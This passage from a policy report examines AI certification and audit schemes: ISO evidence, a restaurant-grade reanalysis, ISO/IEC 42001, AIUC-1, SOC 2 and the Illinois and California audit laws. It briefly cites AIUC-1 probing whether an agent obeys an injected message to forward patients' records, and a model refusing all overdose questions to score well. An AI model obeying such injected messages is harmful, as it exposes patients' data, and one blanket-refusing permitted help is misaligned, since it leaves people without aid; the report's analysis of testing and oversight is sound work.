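ISO 9001 applies the same approach to the quality of products and services. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 companies in all. Certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at certified companies. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

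These differences in how the companies fared don't establish that quality improved. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a company could grow because the certificate let it bid for more contracts, even if it made its products exactly as before. Companies already planning to expand might also be more likely to apply, and a matched comparison can't fully rule that out. The injury figures measure conduct more directly, and they show the smallest change.

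Of the ISO studies, those by Potoski and Prakash provide the best evidence that certification changes conduct. The study by King and colleagues suggests that certification mostly reveals existing conduct, and the California study is compatible with either view.

### Certificates without the practice behind them

Facilities certified to ISO 14001 vary greatly in how well they implement it. One may use its procedures every day, while another updates the paperwork shortly before the annual audit and ignores it for the rest of the year. This variation may be one reason studies of the standard's average effect conflict.

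This symbolic adoption happens partly because customers can't see a supplier's practices and so often demand the certificate instead. Ford, GM and Toyota announced they would prefer suppliers with ISO 14001. Car industry suppliers were then much more likely to get the certificate, although King and colleagues found no sign that they had been more likely to have a working system beforehand. Some may have built a good system in response. But a supplier that cared only about keeping Ford's business had no reason to do more than the auditor would check.

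Companies adopt other practices symbolically too. King and colleagues cite Westphal and Zajac, who found that companies adopted long-term incentive plans for executives without using them, and did much the same with share buyback plans.

ISO 14001 seems especially easy to adopt symbolically. Potoski and Prakash point out that any firm can join, however bad its record, and that it has to commit to improving but doesn't have to show that it has. They add that the standard seems to have no way to punish members that break its rules. They suggest that it works anyway because outside auditors make deliberate neglect harder and the management system helps well-meaning firms find violations they didn't know about. The managers and regulators they interviewed often said that the audits discouraged shirking. This explanation is reasonable, but their data don't test it.

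A firm can also follow a practice when it is audited and let it lapse later. King and colleagues describe how quality controls broke down at a Bridgestone-Firestone plant during a strike. The plant produced faulty tyres, and both the tyre maker and Ford, which couldn't observe the plant's controls, suffered severe losses.

Empty certificates usually come to light only after an accident, like the fire at the certified factory in Pakistan, or when somebody repeats the assessor's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is. With software, even repeating the work may not show whether a certificate was empty, because the product may have changed since the assessment. CDEI notes that more detailed certificates tend to have shorter useful lives.

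### When adoption is real

Cihon and colleagues conclude from the management literature that well-built schemes can change corporate practice. For ISO 14001, they cite evidence that certified firms tend to have the practices the standard requires, and that firms with those practices tend to perform better. King and colleagues found the same two associations. But in the example of the 100 factories, both would hold even if no factory had built a system in order to get the certificate. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that certified firms usually have the required practices.

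The conditions that Cihon and colleagues give for real adoption have uneven support. Independent evidence and serious consequences for failure have the strongest support, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. Repeated assessment obviously makes sense for anything that can lapse, but the ISO studies can't isolate its effect because annual audits are part of the standard.

Resources matter at least for joining a scheme, since Potoski and Prakash found that larger facilities were more likely to get ISO 14001 certification. Adopting a scheme's values as part of the firm's identity is the hardest condition to test, because firms that do so may have held those values before they joined.

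### Did restaurant grades prevent illness?

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display, based on public inspections. In 2003, Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The case became the standard example of how a simple public grade can improve conduct.

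*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates the researchers identified. The researchers had themselves assumed the finding was correct during three years of work on food safety. They began to doubt it while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and King County, when they found that hospital admissions varied too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably.

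Jin and Leslie used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data back to 1983 and forward to 2009, and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, mostly from contaminated eggs, which peaked around 1994. Cases were already falling before Los Angeles introduced grades, and they fell in neighbouring counties too. In 1998, reported salmonella cases dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

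As a further check, Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none of them had changed its policy. The model estimated that admissions fell by 24% to 27% as a result, the same range as its estimate for the real reform in Los Angeles.

They also found a mistake in Jin and Leslie's model. It compared food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, which restaurant grades shouldn't affect. Food-borne admissions fell by about 19% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, and other digestive admissions rose by about 9% in both, so the grades apparently had no effect. But the model applied the average of the two trends, a 5% fall, to both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles. This made food-borne admissions in Los Angeles look about 14 points lower than expected and other digestive admissions about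 14 points higher. Together, these errors produced an apparent benefit of about 28 points.

With this mistake corrected, the model still shows a fall of 14% to 18% for 1995 to 1999 if the comparison group is all of the rest of California. The estimate drops to about 10%, and is no longer statistically significant, when Ho and colleagues include campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

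In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They agree that the fall is pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if a chain raised its standards throughout the region.

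The dispute is therefore about why illness fell in the neighbouring counties. The end of the egg outbreak explains this better than spillovers from the grades, which would hide the grades' benefit when Los Angeles is compared with its neighbours. The outbreak began to subside before the grades existed, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of spillovers. It would also be odd if grades in Los Angeles had helped Orange County twice as much as Los Angeles itself. So the neighbouring counties are probably the right comparison, and that comparison shows no visible effect from the grades.

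This doesn't prove that grades are useless, because in the corrected comparison with Southern California, the margin of error for mandatory grades runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that study designs that avoid false alarms can't detect even substantial effects. They also didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, although inspectors may also become more generous when they know that one more point means an A.

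More recent evidence from San Francisco also suggests that exposure affects conduct. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning on the pages of the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced intended purchases by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one. Unlike an ISO certificate, the warning was compulsory, easy to understand and visible to customers as they chose where to eat.

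### How far this carries over to AI developers

The ISO 14001 results are most relevant to certificates for a developer's management system, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. They suggest that a certified developer usually does have such a system, and that certification may improve its conduct somewhat. But the American factories also had to report their toxic waste and admit government inspectors. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would still work if regulation were weaker, and more frequent inspections made facilities more likely to join. A voluntary AI certificate without comparable inspections may achieve less.

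It will also be much harder to find out whether certification reduces serious accidents. Suppose an uncertified developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and certification halves it, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 2,300 developer-years of data from each group. With five developers in each group, collecting that data would take more than 460 years.

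Counting minor incidents would be quicker than counting only serious ones. Ho and colleagues had much more data because they looked at all reported illnesses. For salmonella, Los Angeles had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed cases a year in the late 1990s but only about 210 hospital admissions. However, a certified developer may record more incidents because it looks harder for them, which would make certification appear harmful. The count would be useful only if certified and uncertified developers reported incidents under the same rules and minor incidents were a reasonable guide to serious ones.

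With so few developers, researchers also cannot match certified firms with similar uncertified ones, as they can with factories. No frontier developer closely resembles another in its staff, customers and models. One new method of attack could cause incidents at all of them in the same year, much as the contaminated eggs did across Southern California. Spillovers are also more likely than among restaurants. If a certified developer publishes a better safety test, its uncertified rivals can adopt it within weeks, and a comparison between them would then understate the benefit of certification.

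Researchers could learn more by studying conduct directly and comparing model updates instead of companies. Suppose several developers agree to let an assessor examine a random half of their updates in depth, and the assessor announces which ones before testing starts. If developers complete all the promised tests for 60% of the other updates and 80% of the examined ones, about 80 updates in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, assuming the updates are independent. Ten developers with 16 updates each could supply that many in a year or two. Updates from the same company aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more. It would show whether scrutiny makes developers do the tests, but not whether the tests prevent accidents.

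## What existing AI certificates attest to and what they leave out

A developer can meet every criterion for a certificate and still release a dangerous model, a failure called means-ends decoupling. The best-known AI certificate in 2026 is especially prone to this failure because its criteria cover how a company manages risk, not how its models behave.

### How accurate certificates miss their purpose

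Cihon and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 article by Wijen, explain that designers of a certification scheme may misunderstand what causes a problem and so prescribe the wrong remedy. One mistake is to apply the same criteria to different cases. Requiring reviews by 200 physicians may suit a model that answers patients' questions, but it is wasteful for one that schedules appointments. For a model that calculates chemotherapy doses, ten specialist pharmacists working through difficult cases might find more errors than the 200 physicians would. Separate criteria for each use would work better, but they would cost money to write.

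Criteria can also move a harm instead of reducing it. This is called the "waterbed effect", because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another. If a scheme counts only dangerous answers, a developer can score well by making its model refuse every question about overdoses, but then a parent whose child has swallowed some pills gets no help. To detect this, the scheme would have to count harmful refusals too.

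Rigid rules can also stop a developer from using a better method. For example, a developer might monitor its model in hospitals and be able to correct most errors within hours. If the certification criteria require a full review by physicians before every correction, patients may wait weeks for the fix. The scheme could let developers decide case by case whether a review is needed, but a careless developer would then skip reviews that its model needed.

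### Seven early programmes

In 2021, Cihon and colleagues rated four types of AI certification on how feasible each type was, how well its certificates would match the facts, and how well its criteria would serve their purpose. The ratings are their own judgments, based on seven programmes and the management literature.

| What the scheme certifies | Feasibility | Match with the facts | Fit with the purpose |
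|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by the developer itself | High | Low | Medium |
| AI systems, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |
| People, by a third party | Medium | Low | Low |
| Organisations, by a third party | Medium | High | Medium |

The "high" rating for third-party certification of AI systems is doubtful. The paper's text rates it medium because assessment and enforcement can fall short in practice. Certificates for people received the lowest rating because techniques change quickly and a course can test what someone knows but not whether they will act well.

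The most ambitious of the seven, a European Commission White Paper, proposed compulsory outside assessment of high-risk AI systems and, as Cihon and colleagues interpret it, voluntary self-certification for the rest. The EU later passed a binding AI Act but, according to CEPA, a policy think tank, has postponed some of the most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was still developing its programme in 2021 and now runs a scheme called CertifAIEd.

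The other five were at very different stages in May 2021. Malta's scheme, which still had no applicants, required most systems to have a log stored physically in Malta and a software "harness" to handle specified failures. Australia's chief scientist had proposed a Turing Certification for companies and low-risk AI systems in 2018, but nobody had implemented it, and it was last discussed publicly in 2019. Queen's University in Canada had launched a two-day course for executives but not yet held it. Danish business and consumer groups were developing a label for IT security and responsible use of data. Only Elements of AI, a Finnish course for the general public, had a large enrollment, with more than 500,000 people. Its certificate shows that the holder has learned the basics, so a hospital can't use it to assess a particular model.

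None of the seven certified a company's process for managing AI. Five years later, that is the kind of certificate the leading developers hold.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires a company to run an "AI management system", which means assigning responsibility, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems. 365agents, a certified maker of voice agents, says on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* that an annex lists 38 controls in areas such as data, impact assessment and supplier relationships.

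Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls." A chatbot company and a maker of surgical robots can therefore each choose controls that fit their products, rather than having to meet uniform criteria. But one developer may test a medical model for three months and another for a week, and both may qualify for certification if they assessed the risks and documented their decisions.

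Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditors check the certification bodies. Anthropic got its certificate from Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited (Anthropic, 2025). Certificates last three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year (Salesforce, *ISO 42001:2023*).

In July 2025 the two organisations added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers. The contents listed by ISO (2025) include conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, surveillance, and the suspension of certificates. A binding annex covers how long an audit should take, which should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by promising a quick one. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and by March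 2026 held accreditation from three national bodies (BSI, 2026), so it benefits when unaccredited rivals lose business. Its concern was still reasonable, since Anthropic announced its certificate six months before the standard for certifiers existed.

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders, but their certificates differ in scope. Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models. Anthropic names the certificate on a page about its commercial products and refers consumer users to a different page.

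The public learns little about what the auditors found. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, consists of a sentence or two about the company, a description of the standard and a date. Anthropic makes the certificate available on its website. Neither the announcement nor the register entry lists any weaknesses, although an auditor that spent days inside a fast-growing company would probably have found some.

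### What a hospital can conclude from the certificate

Suppose a hospital is considering Anthropic's newest model. If Anthropic's certificate is current and covers the product, the hospital can reasonably conclude that:

- Anthropic has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, and someone is responsible for it.
- An accredited outside firm has examined that process and is supposed to check it again every year.
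- Anthropic should have records of how it assessed the newest model's risks, which the hospital can ask about.

It can't conclude that:

- the auditor examined the newest model, or that the model existed at the time of the last audit.
- the model rarely makes dangerous mistakes, because the standard sets no limit on them.
- Anthropic made the right decision when it released the model.
- Anthropic is safer than a rival that has no certificate.
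- the hospital's own use of the model meets the standard.

The timing of audits is in itself a serious limitation. If a developer releases a new version every six weeks and the auditor visits once a year, the version on sale will be newer than the last audit for at least 46 weeks in every 52. An auditor who checks the developer's process isn't trying to keep up with versions, but a hospital that buys the system is buying a particular version.

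ISO's environmental certificate did not identify better companies, and this one may not either. The hospital can't use it to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have one. The certificate might distinguish either of them from a start-up with no process for managing risk. However, CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, so a start-up may lack a certificate only because it can't afford one.

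AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* states that AWS customers are not "automatically certified by association." A hospital that puts a certified developer's model into its own triage software, for example, still has to manage the risks of that software.

Companies' announcements can encourage readers to infer more from a certificate than it supports. Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as a key element of its framework. The certificate is decent evidence that Anthropic has procedures for such testing, but much weaker evidence that the testing was rigorous enough for a particular model. Certifiers can be more cautious than their clients. On a certificate for Google under ISO 9001, an older quality standard, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of checking samples.

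### AIUC-1 tests the agent

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certificate in 2025 for AI *agents*, systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing records. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC tests how the agent behaves, for example whether it will obey a message telling it to forward patients' records to a stranger. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that certification involves thousands of these adversarial scenarios, based on real incidents, with testing at least quarterly. An audit firm collects other evidence and writes a report once a year.

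This is much closer to what a hospital wants to know, but the vendor decides what AIUC tests. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that answers billing questions and sell the hospital a different one that orders drugs. Zeltser advises buyers to check the exact agent, tools and model versions covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

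The standard is also weakest on the most serious risks. The controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* require vendors to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser likewise warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas. An agent could therefore pass thousands of tests of whether strangers can trick it, while auditors review little more than paperwork on its protection against the worst misuse.

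AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Vendors choose their own auditors. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified a bad agent and then had to pay for the damage.

Their argument is sound when the risk is large. Suppose passing a doubtful agent would bring AIUC $200,000 in fees and premiums. If the agent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a $5 million claim, the expected loss is $500,000 and AIUC should refuse. If it adds only 2 points, the expected loss is $100,000 and AIUC would expect to profit from passing it. AIUC also has less incentive to refuse if other insurers bear part of the loss.

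KPMG, which holds a certificate for one of its own agents, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. These companies sell AI products to businesses, and none is a leading frontier developer.

### SOC 2 and the joint offering

Many AI companies also have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over areas such as security, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 wasn't designed for AI. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that its SOC 2 report covers ChatGPT for Healthcare. The report should reassure a hospital about how OpenAI protects patients' data, but not about the medical advice ChatGPT gives.

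A SOC 2 report contains far more information than a certificate, but fewer people can read it. According to the company's *Trust Portal*, OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and is available only to customers who log in.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. It is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. A hospital could then get evidence about the vendor's data security and the agent's behaviour together. Desai calls the offering a promising step but warns that customers may mistake narrow findings for a broader endorsement. The warning is more credible than the praise because Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor for AIUC-1.

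### IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE's scheme has criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. The published transparency criteria include six factors that promote transparency, such as making users aware that they are dealing with an AI. Three others work against it, including a company's wish to protect its trade secrets. The criteria come in up to three levels of detail, and the published specification covers only the first.

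IEEE lets assessors adapt the general criteria to an industry or use, which it calls profiling. This is sensible, because a scheduling tool shouldn't be assessed like a chemotherapy calculator, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. For example, one of the six factors is "complete confidence in total system behavior". Nobody can have that in a large language model, so the assessor has to decide how much confidence is enough, and two assessors may well disagree.

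Assessors need IEEE's authorisation, which lasts two years, according to IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition*. IEEE also certifies people who complete its training and offers them short courses on new technologies and laws. These courses partly address the complaint that such certificates become outdated. Neither CertifAIEd nor AIUC-1 appears on the lists of credentials that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their business customers.

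### Judging the process or the results

A rule that someone must assess the risks before every release will still make sense in ten years. But a company can follow it every time and make bad decisions. Meeting a technical threshold, such as resisting 95% of the attacks in a test, reveals more about the model itself, though such thresholds go out of date quickly.

Suppose the test includes every method of attack now in use, and attackers replace a random fifth of their methods each quarter. After a year, the test covers only 41% of current methods (0.8⁴). A model might resist 95% of the attacks in the test but fail against most of the attacks used against it. Updating the test every quarter would keep coverage at 80% or higher.

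A certification scheme can cover both a developer's management system and its product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) describes a working group's proposal for joint certificates of this kind. Some certifiers already sell something similar. Coalfire (2025), for example, offers ISO/IEC 42001 certification together with testing of the client's models. A scheme could also require developers to run the current version of an independent test before each release and delay the release if the model fails. This rule could stay the same for years while the test changed, but whoever maintained the test would have considerable power over the developers.

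### Keeping criteria current

An assessor that repeats an old test every quarter may discover that a system update has broken a safeguard, but it won't discover that the safeguard fails against a new attack unless it also updates the test. AIUC retests systems and also revises its standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, one of the scheme's auditors.

Quarterly revision makes a certificate harder to interpret. An agent certified in January and another certified in October will have met different criteria under the same name, so the hospital needs to know which version applied. Frequent changes also leave outsiders little time to object. AICPA is taking longer to revise its SOC 2 criteria, and KPMG expects the revision to cover newer technologies such as AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the public can comment until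 15 January 2027. That pace is tolerable for rules about passwords and backups, but it would be too slow for a list of attacks on AI agents.

Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic expert reviews of the criteria, a research budget for each scheme, and *sunset clauses*, which end a scheme unless somebody updates it. A sunset clause would stop hospitals from relying on a certificate that everyone in the field knows is obsolete. However, a scheme's staff and certified companies would want it to survive, so the experts might make a few token changes just before the deadline. It would be harder to satisfy the clause with token changes if it required the experts to show that the new criteria catch recent failures.

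### Which harms to cover

People who write a standard tend to focus on their own worries. More than 250 security leaders from large American companies belong to the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the joint offering's sponsors describe it as a review of "business risk". A company that buys AI agents has good reason to worry about leaked data, but less reason to worry about an artist whose work went into the training data or a stranger whom someone defrauds with the agent's help.

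*A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (Zuegel, 2024) proposes a much broader scheme modelled on Fairtrade. Its criteria would include the provider's working conditions, environmental impact and commitment to human rights, as well as the system's privacy and fairness. Civil society groups would lead the scheme, and industry and governments would have at most a symbolic role. The Schwartz Reisman working group would instead have governments choose the objectives, arguing that the experts who draft standards shouldn't make such choices.

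AI experts also disagree about whether to concentrate on present harms, such as bias, or on the dangers of much more advanced AI, and Cihon and colleagues accepted that a scheme may have to take sides. They also worried that the Danish label covered so many topics that companies would struggle to comply with it and outsiders would struggle to understand it. For IEEE's programme, they recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias.

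Separate marks also seem better for a hospital, because a single pass could hide that a developer with excellent working conditions had barely met the safety criteria. The Fairly Trained scheme goes furthest in this direction. It certifies only that a company respected creators' rights in its training data, so its meaning is clear. But narrow certificates will appear mainly for harms that some buyer cares about, and broad ethical ones may not spread widely. Zuegel notes that only 5% of the world's forests are certified, although the Forest Stewardship Council has been certifying them since the 1990s.

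## How laws and agreements attach consequences to an audit

A developer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep selling its models, but in 2026 American lawmakers began to attach legal duties to outside assessment. Illinois passed the first US law requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California passed a law on selecting and regulating the organisations that verify AI systems. Six technology companies also signed an accord with President Trump, promising to bring in outside auditors. The European Union already had its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for developers of the largest models.

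| Scheme | Who must take part | Criteria | Who may assess | Who sees the result | What a bad result costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The law's duties, chiefly following the developer's own safety framework | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | The state and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
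| California's SB 813 | No developer | Still to come | Organisations that the state designates | The state gets a yearly report from each organisation | Nothing specified |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Whether each company's controls work as intended | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | The company should fix the problem |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Companies that sell them in the EU | The AI Act's requirements | Usually the company itself, sometimes an outside body | Regulators | No legal sale, and possible fines |
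| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | The code and the developer's own framework | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

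The audit applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that took in more than $500 million with their affiliates in the previous calendar year. A company that trains an equally capable model with only 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law. If a company like Safe Superintelligence built an extremely powerful model before it had much revenue, it would have to report serious incidents but wouldn't need an auditor.

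From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Because the Act doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

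The obvious way for a developer to get a clean audit report is to promise less. Suppose one developer promises three weeks of testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, and does three weeks. Another promises three months and does two. The first has complied, while the second has a deviation that its auditor must describe, even though it did far more testing. The Act makes weakened promises more visible by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that developers had left most earlier weakenings of their frameworks unannounced.

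The framework also covers only *catastrophic risk*, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A medical model that recommended fatal doses to 60 children in 60 hospitals would not meet this definition, so a hospital could read an Illinois audit that found no problems and learn nothing about the model's clinical tests.

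The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, though the Act's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest". The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably satisfy this by hiring specialists for the job. The audit provisions don't require auditor rotation, a cooling-off period or rechecks by a second assessor. Gujarat's old audit rules were stricter on paper, but auditors there still filed false reports.

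The Act's rules on access are better. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so an audit could consist only of reading and interviews.

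The report is much more informative than a certificate. It must explain whether the developer "substantially complied", describe each material deviation and the reason for it, assess internal controls in detail, and recommend improvements. It must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and the auditor's methods, so a reader can find out whether the auditor ran any tests. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a short summary.

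### Where summaries of the law differ from its text

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk have no later starting date of their own, so both should apply from 2027. Companies will learn about the Act mainly from law firms, and some of the firms' summaries are misleading. Cooley, for example, lists 1 January 2028 as the date the Act takes effect.

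The Illinois Act limits the compliance audit to the section that contains the framework, the transparency reports and the rules on false statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor could find a developer compliant without checking whether it had reported such incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the audit timetable correctly but describes the audit as covering all of the developer's obligations under the Act.

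The most important difference between Cooley's summary and the Act is in what the state gets to see. In the summary, the developer gives the audit report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Under the Act, the developer sends them a redacted report, and they still get a redacted version if they ask to see the report. The developer decides what to redact, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Another provision exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, though developers may resist handing them over.

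The sources also conflict on two smaller points that are easier to settle or ignore. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the signing to 7 July, while Levi and colleagues give 6 July. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single independent audit once a developer is large enough. But Cooley, like Levi and colleagues, describes Illinois as the only state with an audit requirement, and these two accounts are more reliable because they come from law firms that advise on these statutes.

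### What the Illinois penalty is worth

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so an auditor who describes a deviation may give the attorney general grounds for a case, though a bad audit is not itself a violation.

For a developer just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue and a $3 million penalty is 0.6%. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that refused to hire an auditor might save as much in the first year as it paid in penalties for refusing. Refusing would cost more in the second year, and the attorney general could perhaps treat the missing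 publication as a further violation.

The fine does even less to make safety work worthwhile for the developer. In the earlier example of the incentive condition, where the tests cost $40 million, adding the $3 million fine to the loss from failing raises the incentive by $2.4 million with the strict assessor and by $0.6 million with the lax one.

Publication could affect developers much more than fines, if customers, insurers or investors read the reports. A developer that loses a $50 million contract because of a published deviation has lost far more than the maximum fine. Redactions therefore matter more than penalties. A developer can't lawfully redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but many embarrassing findings also concern security or trade secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led the developer to redact them.

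The Act may also increase the chance that someone exposes a false report. It protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. According to LegiScan, the Act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, which matters for employees on other teams, such as an engineer who knows that the promised tests never ran.

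### California begins with the auditors

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

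California is preparing to recognise assessors, called IVOs, but the digest of the final law mentions no duty for developers to hire one and no benefit for those that do. The state's existing frontier AI law doesn't require an independent audit either, as Cooley explains.

A second bill, AB 1405, concerns auditors' conduct. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) reproduces the March 2026 version, which would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any AI audit that a California statute requires. The state would publish each auditor's credentials and a description of its procedures, detailed enough for a third party to judge them, and the public could report misconduct. Auditors would have to keep their evidence for ten years. An auditor couldn't take a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed it in the previous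 12 months.

These rules are stricter than Illinois's. But enrolment is much weaker than accreditation, because under the draft the state would collect an auditor's description of its methods without checking whether they work. The rules would also apply only where another California law requires an audit. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but the digest of the final law does not include that condition.

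A good argument for California's sequence is that if a state requires audits before competent auditors exist, developers will hire incompetent ones and still get their reports. Illinois has taken that risk. Its first audits can begin on the same day as California's deadline, so California's list of auditors may not be ready in time for Illinois developers to use it.

### The presumption that California dropped

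SB 813 was originally a very different bill. The California attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called *multistakeholder regulatory organisations*, for renewable three-year terms. They would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met the requirements. In return, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if it was sued over an injury or property damage caused by a model that was certified when the injury happened.

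The presumption was *rebuttable*, which means that the injured person could still win by proving carelessness. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that anyway, so the presumption may have changed less than it seems to. It would have mattered most when the evidence was thin, as it often is for Potemkin attributes. For example, a patient harmed by a medical model doesn't know how the developer tested it.

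A later draft replaced the certifiers with IVOs, gave the attorney general's role to a proposed commission, and removed the presumption. CalMatters' digests record the change but give no reason for it, so the objections below may not be the ones that persuaded the legislature.
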